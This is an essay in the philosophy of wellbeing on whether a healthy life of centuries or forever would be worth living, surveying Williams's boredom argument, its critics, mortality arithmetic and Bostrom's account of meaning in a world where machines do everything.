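# What would make a very long life worth living

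## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

What would make a very long life worth living is a question in the philosophy of wellbeing, which studies how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A very long life here means a healthy life of several centuries or more, whether or not it ever ends. Suppose a healthy adult is offered several hundred more years without ageing, in a world where machines grow the food, cure the sick and do every job at least as well as a person could. What would have to be true for it to be reasonable for her to accept?

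The added years of a very long life would have to be good for the person living them, and she needs a theory of what makes a life good to judge whether they would be. She would also need a reason to care now about having those years, because she might care no more about pleasant years in the twenty-sixth century than about a stranger's holiday.

It also matters whether she can stop whenever she likes. If she can, she only has to think that the next stretch is probably worth having, and a mistake does her fairly little harm. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an elixir whose effect nobody can reverse, and suicide is not an option. To accept it, she would need to be confident that every century to come would be worth having, including centuries in which she may have changed beyond recognition. Some objections to immortality apply only if she cannot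 stop.

The modern discussion started with Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Affair*, which opened in Prague in November 1922. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is a singer who has lived under a series of aliases for more than three hundred years because of an elixir from the time of the emperor Rudolf II. She has grown bored and cold, and at the end she welcomes death. The British philosopher Bernard Williams used her as the central example in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", where he argued that a long enough life must become boring. The more hopeful side of the debate came largely from people who expected technology to make very long lives possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, asked whether people would ever run out of fun. He later replaced that essay with a series, dated December 2008 to January 2009 in LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, on what would keep a very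 long life enjoyable and worth wanting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a "solved world" in a post-instrumental condition, meaning that machines have removed any practical need for human effort.

### How long is very long

If ageing stopped and a person faced the same risk of death, h, every year, her chance of still being alive after t years would be e^(−ht). Summing those chances over all future years gives an expected remaining life of 1/h years. An annual risk of 0.0007, or seven in ten thousand, gives about 1,430 years.

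Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this calculation for a world in which medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He puts the yearly risk at ages 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, uses 0.07 per cent, and rounds the answer to 1,400 years. The official *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a risk of 0.0714 per cent for the year after the twentieth birthday, which works out at almost exactly 1,400 years. By age 24 the risk is 0.0915 per cent, above Bostrom's range, and the answer falls below 1,100 years. The tables cover the whole population, including people who are ill, so some gap is unsurprising.

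| Risk held constant at the level of | Yearly risk | Expected remaining life | Chance of 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American males aged 20 | 0.001028 | 970 years | 36% |
| All Americans aged 24 | 0.000915 | 1,090 years | 40% |
| All Americans aged 20 | 0.000714 | 1,400 years | 49% |
| Bostrom's round figure | 0.0007 | 1,430 years | 50% |
| All Americans aged 10 | 0.000098 | 10,200 years | 91% |

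In the American mortality tables, the risk of death is lowest at age ten, and a person who kept that risk for life could expect to live about 10,000 more years. Bostrom calls his own figure of 1,400 years conservative because advanced medicine could also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. At 2024 death rates, a 20-year-old American can expect to live 59.7 more years. The difference between that and Bostrom's figure comes entirely from the way the risk of death rises with age.

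The figure 1/h is an average, and lifespans vary widely around it. At an annual risk of 0.0007, half of all people die within 990 years, while about one in eight lives past 3,000. Expected remaining life is also the same at every age, so someone who has already lived a thousand years can expect another 1,430. She never nears the end of an allotted span, so she can't rely on old age to settle whether she should go on living.

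Anyone who faces a constant yearly risk of death h, however small, will eventually die, because the chance of surviving t years, e^(−ht), shrinks towards zero as t grows. A person has a real chance of living for ever only if the risk falls fast enough that the sum of all future risks stays finite. If the risk began at 0.0007 a year and halved every century, that sum would be 0.14, and the chance of never dying would be about 87 per cent.

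Which arguments apply depends on how long the life is. For a life of a few centuries, the question is whether one person's tastes and attachments can last through ten ordinary careers. Over millennia, the worry is that fun would run out, which Yudkowsky considers for lives of ten thousand or a million years. Some arguments apply only to an endless life. If a person can tell apart only finitely many experiences, for example, an endless life must repeat itself. But 1,430 years at three meals a day comes to about 1.6 million meals, and twenty-one ingredients, each either included or left out, give about two million combinations, enough to make every meal different, though not all of them would be good.

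Another argument of this kind holds that, given endless time, whatever can happen will happen, including lasting boredom. Suppose the yearly chance of losing interest in life for good is a constant b, and the yearly chance of death is h. The chance that boredom comes before death is then b/(b + h). If b is 0.0001 and h is 0.0007, that chance is one in eight, and it approaches certainty as h approaches zero. So an immortal has to worry about even a tiny b, while a person who can expect 1,430 more years may well die before losing interest. Nobody knows what b is, or whether it stays constant.

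Williams's argument may apply even to a life of a few centuries. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher sets out the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that the argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an immortal one.

### Whether every year counts the same

Bostrom uses his figure of 1,400 years to assess the gamble of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might bring rejuvenation or kill everyone. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. If only the number of years matters, the gamble raises life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below about 97 per cent, since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97.

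That sum treats the 1,300th year as worth exactly as much as the 30th. It also makes 1,400 years at a thirty-fifth of today's quality equal in value to 40 years at full quality, though probably few people would be indifferent between those two lives. Bostrom relaxes the assumption because, he observes, few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He makes each extra year add less value than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. Under the standard formula, value grows as the number of years to the power 0.74, so a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much.

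Bostrom rejects a sharper view, which he calls the "full cup", that life beyond about seventy years adds little of value. He thinks this intuition confuses age with what age now brings, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of autonomy. Without these, it is unclear why a seventieth birthday should matter. This argument is persuasive, but it only removes a reason for thinking the extra years worthless. Whether they would be worth having depends on what is good for a person.

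### Three theories of wellbeing

Something has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, and intrinsic value when it is good in itself. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as its example of a purely instrumental good. Most activities have both kinds of value. A nurse's work heals patients, and she may also find it absorbing and enjoy the company. In a post-instrumental condition, machines can do the healing, so her work keeps only its intrinsic value. Much of the disagreement is about how much intrinsic value nursing, or any other activity, has.

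The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division "now-standard" but argues against it and for a broader one. Parfit's division is coarse, but it is useful here because the three families lead to different conclusions about long lives.

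According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the one that makes her happiest. On this view, a life can stay good indefinitely, as long as pleasure outweighs pain. Repetition makes it worse only if it feels bad. If technicians could keep up the pleasure by acting directly on the brain, a hedonist would not think the life was worse for lacking its former activities.

According to desire theories, the best life is the one that best fulfils a person's desires over its whole course. A very long life can be a problem on this view because the person might run out of desires. Machines raise a different problem because they could give the person new desires that are trivially easy to satisfy. The simplest version of the theory doesn't easily explain what would be wrong with that.

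On an objective list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Whether a very long life would be worth living depends on which goods are on the list. A person could go on accumulating knowledge for millennia. Achievement seems harder to sustain, at least if a real achievement has to make a difference that no machine could have made more easily. Flourishing, in the sense of wellbeing with several parts such as health, relationships, purpose and enjoyment, is closest to this kind of theory.

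The families differ over a case that Yudkowsky borrows from the novel *Permutation City*, in which someone alters himself so that he has fun spending a thousand years carving table legs. A hedonist should call this a very good life. A desire theorist should probably agree, unless she gives weight to what the carver wanted before he altered himself. Defenders of an objective list can say that he lives badly, however cheerful he is, because he has no friends and almost nothing left to learn. A reader's reaction to the carver is a decent guide to which theory she already holds.

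### Pleasant, meaningful, worth continuing

A pleasant life feels good to live, while a meaningful life involves the person in something worthwhile beyond her own enjoyment. A life can be pleasant or meaningful because of what has happened so far, but whether she has reason to continue living depends on the years ahead.

A life can have one of these three and lack another. The carver's life is pleasant and, on most accounts, meaningless. Someone who spends a decade nursing a sick parent may find the time meaningful but not at all pleasant. And a person can look back on four good centuries, regret none of them, and find nothing she wants to stay for. She lacks what Williams calls a categorical desire, one that gives a person a reason to go on living. Wanting a comfortable bed tonight matters only if she will be alive tonight, whereas wanting to finish a cathedral can give her a reason to be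 alive next year. A person offered more centuries has to ask above all whether she has such a desire, although pleasure and meaning are among the most likely sources of one.

### Objectives and proxies

People who want machines to meet their needs have to give each machine an objective, a quantity that designers build or train it to increase. No instrument measures wellbeing directly, so designers have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

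Quality-adjusted life years are an example from health economics. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being*, they roughly measure how healthy a person is, and researchers frequently use them to indicate welfare. A year in full health counts as one, so Elina Makropulos would have scored about 340 by the time she wanted to die, if her health had held. The measure works tolerably well as a proxy for welfare among ordinary patients, because illness is a large part of what makes their lives go badly. In a world without illness, everyone would get the same score each year, whether they were enthralled or desperate.

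An accurate measure can still make a bad objective if it leaves things out. LessWrong's entry on Fun Theory says a common mistake is to take one element of human preferences and maximise only that. It lists love, learning, challenge and aesthetic stimulation, as well as pleasure, among the things people need.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Nobody has lived a very long life, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can test claims about what must happen. For example, one coherent description of a long life that stays bearable is enough to refute the claim that every long life becomes unbearable. Argument and fiction are much less useful for judging how likely an outcome is. Danaher remarks in his IEET essay that no one really knows whether Elina's wish to die after 342 years is typical of how a real person would feel.

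Surveys record what people want now, when they imagine a future they have not experienced, and there is some reason to distrust what they imagine. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated this reluctance. If even they misjudge what life is worth to a patient they are responsible for, a healthy respondent's guess about herself at 600 deserves little weight as a forecast, though it is still good evidence of what she would choose today.

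Experiments can isolate causes. A psychologist can vary the difficulty of a task, or take away a person's control over it, and measure the effect on boredom. But the results cover only hours or months, and even a year-long experiment would sample less than a thousandth of the life Bostrom describes. Studies of actual lives can cover about a century, but at 2024 death rates only 2.1 per cent of Americans would live to 100, and Arias and colleagues estimate that those who do would live another 2.2 years on average. Failing health and the deaths of friends also affect almost everything the very old could report, which makes it hard to separate out the effect of time itself.

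Mathematical models can show exactly what follows from a set of premises, but not whether the premises are true. The formula b/(b + h), for example, is correct for any constant b, but algebra can't determine the value of b. Attempts to build machines that serve human flourishing are useful in a different way, because designers have to commit to a definition of flourishing and can then see where it goes wrong. A failure can be enough to reject a particular proxy for wellbeing, but success is weaker evidence, since no such system has yet served anyone for a whole lifetime and a proxy that tracks wellbeing for a year could still diverge from it over a century.

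## The argument that a long enough life must become boring

In Bernard Williams's telling, Elina Makropulos took the elixir at 42 and has stayed that age for three hundred years. She refuses another dose, which would give her three hundred more. Williams thinks she is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her, not because of bad luck or an unusual temperament. He thinks other people would also become bored if they lived long enough.

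### Reasons to stay alive

Williams's case for categorical desires starts with a man who considers suicide and decides against it. Some desire must have led him to that decision. It can't be one he has only on the assumption that he will be alive, such as wanting a comfortable bed tonight, because he was deciding whether to stay alive. Williams calls desires that depend on that assumption conditional, and those that don't categorical.

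Williams also thinks death is normally bad because it stops people from satisfying their categorical desires. This implies that death is no longer a misfortune for someone who has lost all such desires. These desires need not be grand, and few people depend on a single one. Williams describes a "nexus of projects" and thinks a person's life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them went. He doubts that the bare wish to stay alive, without a desire for something else, could sustain someone who is seriously asking whether to go on.

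He sets two conditions for wanting to live forever. The person who lives on must be the same person who is choosing now, and the life ahead must offer some hope for her present aims. John Martin Fischer, a leading critic of the argument, calls these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. They lead to a dilemma. If Elina's character stays fixed, only a limited range of things can appeal to her, and eventually she will have done them all. If her character changes enough for new things to appeal, the woman who enjoys them may not be Elina, or may have a life that holds nothing Elina now wants.

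In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman (2020) support the second half of the dilemma with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years but change her personality completely. She would hate the music she now loves, drop her closest friends and take up work she now finds bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If they are right, people care about more than how many good years they get. But the treatment changes the patient all at once, whereas Elina would change over centuries.

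### What the argument requires

Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument in thirteen numbered steps. They can be shortened to seven:

1. A person with no categorical desires will become permanently and intolerably bored, and will then have no reason to live.
2. Every categorical desire runs out in a finite time.
3. A person has only finitely many categorical desires to pursue.
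4. So a person who pursues them all will come to the end of them in a finite time.
5. An endless life is longer than any finite time, so an immortal who pursues her categorical desires will end up with no reason to live.
6. An immortal who pursues none has no reason to live in the first place.
7. Living without a reason to live is undesirable, so immortality is undesirable.

Most of the dispute is about whether every desire runs out and whether there are only finitely many desires. Williams needs both claims, because one inexhaustible desire would be enough for an eternal life, and so would an endless supply of desires that each run out.

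Even if both claims are true, they don't establish when the desires run out, which matters a great deal for a life that is very long but not endless. Suppose a woman has forty possible pursuits, each of which would hold her interest for 25 years. They will last her 1,000 years if she takes them one at a time, or about 333 years if she always pursues three at once. At a yearly risk of death of 0.0007, her chance of living long enough to exhaust them is 50 per cent if she takes them one at a time and 79 per cent if she pursues three at once. With four hundred pursuits taken one at a time, the chance falls to about one in 1,100. Williams could therefore be right about immortals even if his argument has very little bearing on someone who can expect to live another 1,430 years.

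### Whether there are finitely many things to want

There seems to be no limit to the number of things a person could take up, and new ones keep appearing. Gorman points out in a later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, that nobody in 1950 could have foreseen that a person might devote their life to becoming a skilled hacker. So Gorman replaces the claim with a more careful one, that each person can take a genuine interest in only a finite number of things. For example, someone may badly want to share her grandmother's passion for opera, go again and again, and still feel nothing.

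Needing a new interest doesn't produce one. Gorman compares an interest adopted to avoid boredom with a passenger's interest in finding her seat on a flight to London, which matters to her only because she wants to get there. Similarly, if a pursuit matters to someone only as a way of having something to live for, it can't be what she lives for. Gorman links this to what Williams calls alienation, which happens when people have to act on projects they don't recognise as their own.

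This makes Williams's claim more plausible but doesn't establish it. Ruling out opera, golf and a thousand other things still leaves infinitely many if there were infinitely many to start with, as Gorman recognises. Williams would have to show that human character shrinks the list to a finite one, but he mostly just asserts this. A person's past opens up new interests as well as closing off old ones. Someone who has learned Japanese can come to care about Japanese poetry, which might not have interested her before.

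### Whether every desire runs out

Several philosophers have proposed desires that nobody could finish satisfying. Pereira and Timmerman list the desires to read every novel, since people keep writing them, and to pursue truth or justice. J. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines a musician who wants to master every instrument and, once she has, invents more. Gorman objects that a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would not be a new challenge. The musician needs an endless series of instruments that differ in interesting ways, and it is far from clear that such a series exists.

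Gorman's own candidate is the desire to paint one's best painting yet. Finishing a masterpiece satisfies the desire without ending it, because the painter can then try to surpass it. This is a better example, but her improvements could go on for ever and still become too small for anyone to see. If each painting closes half the remaining gap to the best she could possibly do, every one is her best yet, but after twenty the gap is about a millionth of its original size. Gorman replies to this kind of worry that people may be unable to imagine how much they could improve in an endless life. That is fair, but it is also a reason not to count on such improvement. Another candidate is the desire to do one good deed a day, which lasts as long as other people need help. Whether mathematics and science could provide endless things to learn is a separate question.

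Shelly Kagan doubts that new examples of an old pleasure are enough to prevent boredom. He thinks that after billions of great artworks, a museum-goer would still see things she had not seen before, but their novelty would no longer engage her. Pereira and Timmerman reply that this doesn't seem true of everything people want. It would be absurd, they say, to tell someone that a close friendship was worthless to her because she had already had the maximum number of them.

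### Pleasures that bear repeating

Fischer thinks Williams overlooks the pleasures people are happy to repeat. Someone may want to climb Everest only once, but a favourite piece of music or the New Year fireworks stay enjoyable if they aren't repeated too often. Fischer also accuses Williams of a double standard. Williams demands that an endless life contain something so absorbing at every moment that boredom is "unthinkable", but nobody asks this of a life of eighty years, which can be well worth living despite many dull afternoons.

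Gorman answers the charge of a double standard by separating four kinds of boredom:

| | It passes | It is permanent, and she is right about it |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom with one thing | A television series after four episodes in a row | Coin collecting, once years of it have left her nothing to be interested in |
| Boredom with everything | A day when nothing appeals | Nothing is left in the world that could ever interest her |

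Only permanent boredom with everything threatens a person's reason to live. On this reading, Williams thinks such boredom would destroy any life, long or short, and that an endless life is bound to reach it. He therefore does not hold immortals to a higher standard, which answers Fischer's complaint. This seems to be the best interpretation of Williams, and it makes his argument depend entirely on whether people's desires run out.

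Gorman's answer about repeatable pleasures is less convincing. On Gorman's account, people get bored with a thing when they have used up every way of engaging with it, even if it is as pleasant as ever. A life of good meals and music might therefore be full of pleasure and still give nobody a reason to continue it. That fits some people better than others. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, describes someone who walks at dawn, works in the garden and watches the sunset over a glass of wine, and it isn't obvious that this person must ever tire of this routine. According to the philosopher Larry Temkin, Derek Parfit told him that he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, though Parfit had only an ordinary lifetime to test this. Still, if someone looks forward to tomorrow's walk and would be sorry to miss it, it's hard to see why that can't be part of her reason to be alive tomorrow.

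A. W. Moore suspects that which side a philosopher takes in this dispute depends more on temperament than on evidence. Thomas Nagel, who can't imagine becoming bored with life, has wondered whether Williams is just more easily bored than he is.

### Becoming someone else

The other half of the dilemma concerns a person who does acquire new desires. Aaron Smuts takes Williams to require that an immortal keep exactly the categorical desires she has now, and calls this "far too demanding". People change their desires all the time, giving up some projects while in the middle of others, and nobody thinks they have ceased to exist. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads of a rope, none of which runs the whole length.

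Gorman thinks Smuts has misread Williams, who can allow desires to change as long as the new ones grow out of the person's character. Williams concedes that someone might regain an interest in a remote future if she could see the series of changes leading to it, which grants much of Smuts's point. But Pereira and Timmerman cite Marya Schechtman's reply that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. A generous young woman who learned that she would gradually turn into a cruel old one would take little comfort in how slowly it happened.

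David Benatar's objection is harder to answer. A small child has almost none of the desires she will have at forty and would find many of them baffling. One philosopher who co-wrote the survey wanted as a child to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher was. If people have no reason to live on into a future that doesn't fulfil their present aims, children have no reason to grow up, which is absurd. Williams's defenders can say that an adult, unlike a child, has settled values to lose. That might explain why an adult should care less about a future in which she has changed greatly, but it doesn't show that she has no reason to care about it.

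How often a person must choose whether to go on living also matters. Suppose half of a woman's aims survive each century. In a thousand years she will have kept only about a thousandth of her present aims, so she might reasonably feel little concern now for the person she will be then. But if she can decide a century at a time, she only ever has to choose for someone who shares half her aims. Each dose of Elina's elixir lasted three hundred years, so taking one committed her to a long time but not to eternity.

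A person's risk of running out of interests depends partly on how many she has. Suppose she starts with five, and each change in her life either adds one or removes one. If gains and losses are equally likely, then in an endless life she is certain to have none at some point. If she gains five for every four she loses, on average, the chance that this ever happens is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If she had started with twenty interests, it would be about 1 per cent. No one knows the true ratio of gains to losses over centuries, but if gains outnumber losses in this simple model, a person with many separate interests is much safer than one with a single great passion. Wisnewski and others have also noted that a person who has run out of desires may acquire more later.

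### Forgetting

Boredom with something familiar depends on remembering it. Christopher Belshaw observes that the twentieth *Hamlet* is tedious only to someone who recalls the other nineteen. Williams imagines immortals who learn nothing and forget nothing, but Greene sees no reason why people who live longer should remember more. A mind that lived for ever and forgot nothing would, on plausible assumptions, need an infinitely large brain. Greene also thinks medicine could treat boredom directly, as it now treats depression. His most interesting proposal, though, relies only on the kind of memory people already have. That memory would be fairly accurate about the recent past and fade slowly, and similar experiences would come at least a few hundred years apart.

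Suppose a woman's memories fade completely after 150 years, and she has twelve pursuits, including chess, that each take her 25 years to exhaust. She goes through all twelve in 300 years and then starts again. When she returns to chess, she hasn't played for 275 years, and her last memory of playing vanished 125 years ago. She remembers only her last six pursuits, so the game is completely new to her.

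If she rotates through n pursuits, spending d years on each, she returns to each one after (n − 1) × d years away. She won't notice the repetition if that gap is longer than her memory lasts. Eight pursuits of 25 years each would be enough here, because she would be away from each one for 175 years. In 1,430 years she would go through her twelve pursuits nearly five times without ever feeling that she was repeating herself.

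Real memories fade at different rates. Gorman points out that people remember the day they finished school but forget what they did ten days later, so the pursuits that absorbed her most might be the last she forgot. If her memories of chess lasted 400 years, she would need eighteen pursuits to avoid noticing the repetition. She would also have to avoid her old letters and photographs and the chess federation's records.

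Forgetting on this scale raises the question of whether she is still the same person. At 300 years into the cycle, she can remember nothing of its beginning. On the strictest memory theory, someone is the same person as an earlier one only if she can remember that person's experiences, so she is no longer the woman who started. A well-known problem with this theory is that the woman at year 300 remembers year 200, and the woman at year 200 remembered year 100, so it implies that she is the same person from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 300, but not from 100 to 300. Most memory theorists avoid this by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, which she has. David Lewis instead accepted that a man like Methuselah might be many persons with overlapping lives. The case that she remains the same person is stronger under Greene's scheme than in the series of separate lives that Williams considered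 and rejected, in which each life begins with no memory of the one before.

### Whether unnoticed repetition is still a loss

Roy Perrett finds the prospect of a life like Greene's, in which she would work for 25 years to become good at chess, lose it all, and do it again, "nauseating". Gorman imagines a therapist who can help a patient enjoy life only by giving her a pill that erases part of her memory, so that old pleasures feel new. Anyone who dislikes that idea may come to find Greene's life futile too. Even without noticing any particular repetition, a thoughtful woman of 1,000 who knows how her memory works can infer that she has probably mastered chess before. She might not mind, or it might spoil the game for her. Some people happily reread *Harry Potter* whenever it fades from memory, and others can't see the point.

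Hedonists should say that she loses nothing as long as the inference doesn't upset her. On a desire theory, whether she loses anything depends on what she wants. If she wants to enjoy learning chess, she gets her wish every time, but not if she wants to do something she has never done before, however new it seems.

On an objective list theory, how much she loses depends on the good. She loses a lot of knowledge, because she never has more than 150 years' worth at once. A new friendship is no worse because she has forgotten earlier friends, although forgetting them was itself a loss. Perrett seems to be right about goods that have to accumulate, but he is much less persuasive about those that are complete each time they happen, which include many of the best things in life.

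If she stops after one round, she dies, so avoiding repetition gains her no new experiences. Greene discusses Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes overall. Even on that view, a contented second round would leave her lifetime welfare unchanged. David Blumenfeld thinks that someone who had run out of real novelty could reasonably choose to stop, but as Greene notes, going on would not spoil what came before.

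### A world that moves on

Most of this debate is about having too much of the same thing, but Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds a different danger in a short passage that Williams's readers usually skip. Williams says there that if Elina's experiences were "very various" instead of repetitive, she could keep her character only by withdrawing from them. Behrendt thinks this is a separate problem, because Elina would still have her categorical desires but the world would no longer be a place where she could pursue them with any conviction.

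Behrendt illustrates this with the grumbling associated with old age, about shops closing, manners declining and books coming out only on screens. Each change is small, and the grumbler can still enjoy what she likes, such as playing her CDs at home. But part of what she valued was that other people cared about the same things, a background that Behrendt calls "communal value scaffolding". As that background disappears, she retreats to protect what she loves, and finds that it means less to her in isolation. Her retreat is self-defeating because she still cares, whereas a bored person withdraws because she has nothing left to want.

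An endless supply of novels or paintings would not help, because novelty is what troubles Behrendt. Estrangement might also set in sooner than boredom. Forty pursuits could last a thousand years, but changes in fashion, technology and language can leave a person behind within a few decades. Behrendt's familiar examples convincingly describe what happens to some people, but they are weaker support for the idea that estrangement must build up until it ruins a life, since plenty of people adapt.

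Elina's position was also unusually bad because she alone lived so long. If everyone lived for centuries, the people who shared her tastes would still be around, though some would have moved on to other interests. Greene's fading memory would also help, since a woman who can't remember the world of 150 years ago is unlikely to miss it.

### Whether to take the bet

Gorman concludes that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Williams drew from his argument. To enjoy an endless life, a person would need either a desire she could pursue with interest for ever or the ability to return happily to things she had exhausted and forgotten. The only sure way to find out whether she has either is to live far longer than anyone has, so philosophers who are confident that they would never be bored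 are extrapolating from a few decades.

Gorman then sets out the choice as a decision table. Taking the elixir has infinite value for someone who would stay interested and infinitely negative value for someone who would not, while refusing it has a modest finite value in both cases. Ordinary decision theory cannot weigh a 3 per cent chance of the bad outcome against a 97 per cent chance of the good one, because both values remain infinite when multiplied by their probabilities. Gorman therefore advises caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, because it may mean missing an infinite good.

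If the life is finite, the infinities disappear, and then it matters most whether she can stop. If each good year counts as +1 and each bored year as −1, a life of 1,430 more years can be compared with the 60 that a young American can now expect. If she runs out of interests after 300 years, like Elina, and the elixir is irreversible, she gets 300 good years and 1,130 bad ones, a total of −830. If she can stop, and takes ten years to decide, she gets +290, which is still far more than 60. She should therefore accept a reversible elixir however likely she is to turn out like Elina, but an irreversible one only if that chance is below about 61 per cent. The calculation is crude, and a year of despair may well be worse than a good year is good, but it suggests that Gorman's caution is mainly a reason to refuse a life that one can't leave.

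Michael Hauskeller has defended Williams on a similarly modest reading. His defence requires only that a person might run out of things to live for, and that if she does, her death will have come too late, just as a death at 30 usually comes too early. This contradicts the common assumption that putting death off can only help. Being able to end her life makes the problem less serious, but she has to recognise when the time has come. Someone whose interests have faded over decades may drift on for decades more. A person might also end a life that treatment for depression would have made worth living again.

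### Whether valuing needs a deadline

Samuel Scheffler has an objection to immortality that would hold even if nobody ever got bored. He argues that people can value things only because their time is limited. As Greene reports the argument, health and safety matter to people because they understand illness, danger and loss, and beings who could not die would have no such concepts. Scheffler makes the same claim about more complex goods, including creativity, humour and solidarity. On this view, decisions would also lose their point, because an immortal who chose medicine over music would only be postponing a life in music, whereas someone with sixty years left would be giving it up.

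Time would still be limited in a very long life, though not by much. With a 0.07 per cent risk of dying each year, a woman who puts off writing her novel for ten years has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying before she starts. If she puts it off for a century, the chance is still under 7 per cent. Smuts worries that immortals would sink into apathy because they would lose nothing by waiting, and even mortals with odds like these might procrastinate a good deal.

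The economist Tjalling Koopmans described an extreme case, the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Suppose a celebration gets 1 per cent better each year a person delays it. An immortal who cares equally about all future years should always wait one more year, so she never celebrates. A 0.07 per cent yearly risk of death doesn't solve the problem, because waiting a year still gains her more than it risks.

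Greene answers that people care more about the near future than the distant one, and that living longer need not change this. A woman who cares 2 per cent less about the celebration for each year of delay will hold it now. If an immortal cared nothing for what happened more than a thousand years ahead, she would decide within the same limits as someone who expected to live another thousand years. Some philosophers think this bias is irrational. Greene replies that a slight bias may be reasonable for someone whose life has no end, because it prevents endless postponement.

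He also argues that time can be scarce without anyone dying. Suppose that people lived as they do now but, instead of dying, retired for ever into a machine that kept them blissful. If what they did before retirement mattered more than the bliss, they would have the same reason as mortals not to delay it. Time could also be scarce for immortals who devoted themselves to helping people with short lives, because those people can't wait. Niko Kolodny gives Scheffler a simpler reply, that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they have little idea that they will die.

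These replies show that valuing doesn't depend on the prospect of one's own death. Scheffler may still be right that people could not value anything if they could never lose anything, but a person can lose a great deal without dying. For example, only one mathematician can be the first to prove a theorem, and a daughter is five for only one year, however long her mother lives.

David Beglin has a related worry, that a person with a great many projects might care less about each of them, and this one does apply to very long lives. Twenty years spent on a cathedral would be a third of the time a young adult can now expect, but only 1.4 per cent of 1,430 years. But it isn't clear that people value their commitments by the share of their lives they take up. A woman of eighty doesn't usually care less about a school friend because her schooldays are now a smaller part of her life.

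## Challenge and control when machines can do everything better

Someone with centuries ahead of her and plenty she still wants to do may find that nobody needs her to do any of it. Suppose she wants to build a house, which would take her two years, and machines could build a better one by tomorrow evening. If she only wants shelter, she should ask the machines. The practical value of her effort is the difference it makes to the outcome, which is zero or negative whenever a machine would have done at least as well without her.

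This problem is separate from boredom, because the house-builder still has desires, while Elina Makropulos has run out of them. But many desires are for results, which machines can supply without help from the person who wants them.

Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that nobody could look forward to an age of leisure and abundance "without a dread", as quoted in The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*. He expected people to be four to eight times richer within a hundred years, with hardly any work to do. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom estimates that people work only about a quarter less. They took most of the gains as extra consumption, much of it competitive. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht, for example, can keep outspending each other indefinitely. But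 wanting more money keeps people at work only while somebody will pay for their labour, and hardly anyone will if AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply.

### When leisure loses its point too

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with this by developing a leisure culture, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, art, sport, food and nature. Deep redundancy occurs when machines are also better than people at the things people do for themselves in their spare time.

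Tiny robots could condition a woman's body while she sleeps so that she needn't run to keep fit, and an AI could edit Italian into her brain so that she needn't study it. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes how Bostrom extends this to parenting. If an AI nanny were warmer, more stimulating and even flawed in the right ways, parents who insisted on raising their child themselves would always be doing the child some harm. Davis draws the general lesson that much of the value of such activities is instrumental, even when people think it is intrinsic. A runner can test this by asking whether she would still go out in the rain if running did nothing for her health.

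The parenting case is less convincing than the others because it assumes that a child needs good care and that it doesn't matter who provides it. A six-year-old who wants her father to watch her swim wants him in particular, so a machine can't grant her wish by being a better spectator. But a child whom a machine had looked after from birth might want the machine to watch.

### What Bostrom thinks would be left

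According to The Independent, Bostrom describes "five rings of defence" against futility. In the book they are pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose and "sociocultural entanglement".

He starts with pleasure, which he says in the interview might be the most important thing, though uninteresting to discuss. He thinks people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try the pleasures advanced technology would offer.

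Bostrom uses "texture" to mean what a pleasure is about. A person can take pleasure in beauty, in understanding something true, or in admiring someone good, and machines could enlarge her mind so that she appreciated far more than anyone can now. Her appreciation wouldn't become redundant, because nobody else can do it for her. Even small pleasures might keep their value. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's remark that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a person's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier.

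So far the person is only enjoying things. Activity for its own sake, such as dancing, gives her something to do, and artificial purpose gives her something to aim at. Bostrom's example of artificial purpose is golf. A golfer wants to get the ball into eighteen holes by hitting it with a club, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve her goal. Because the permitted means are part of the goal, no machine can achieve it for her.

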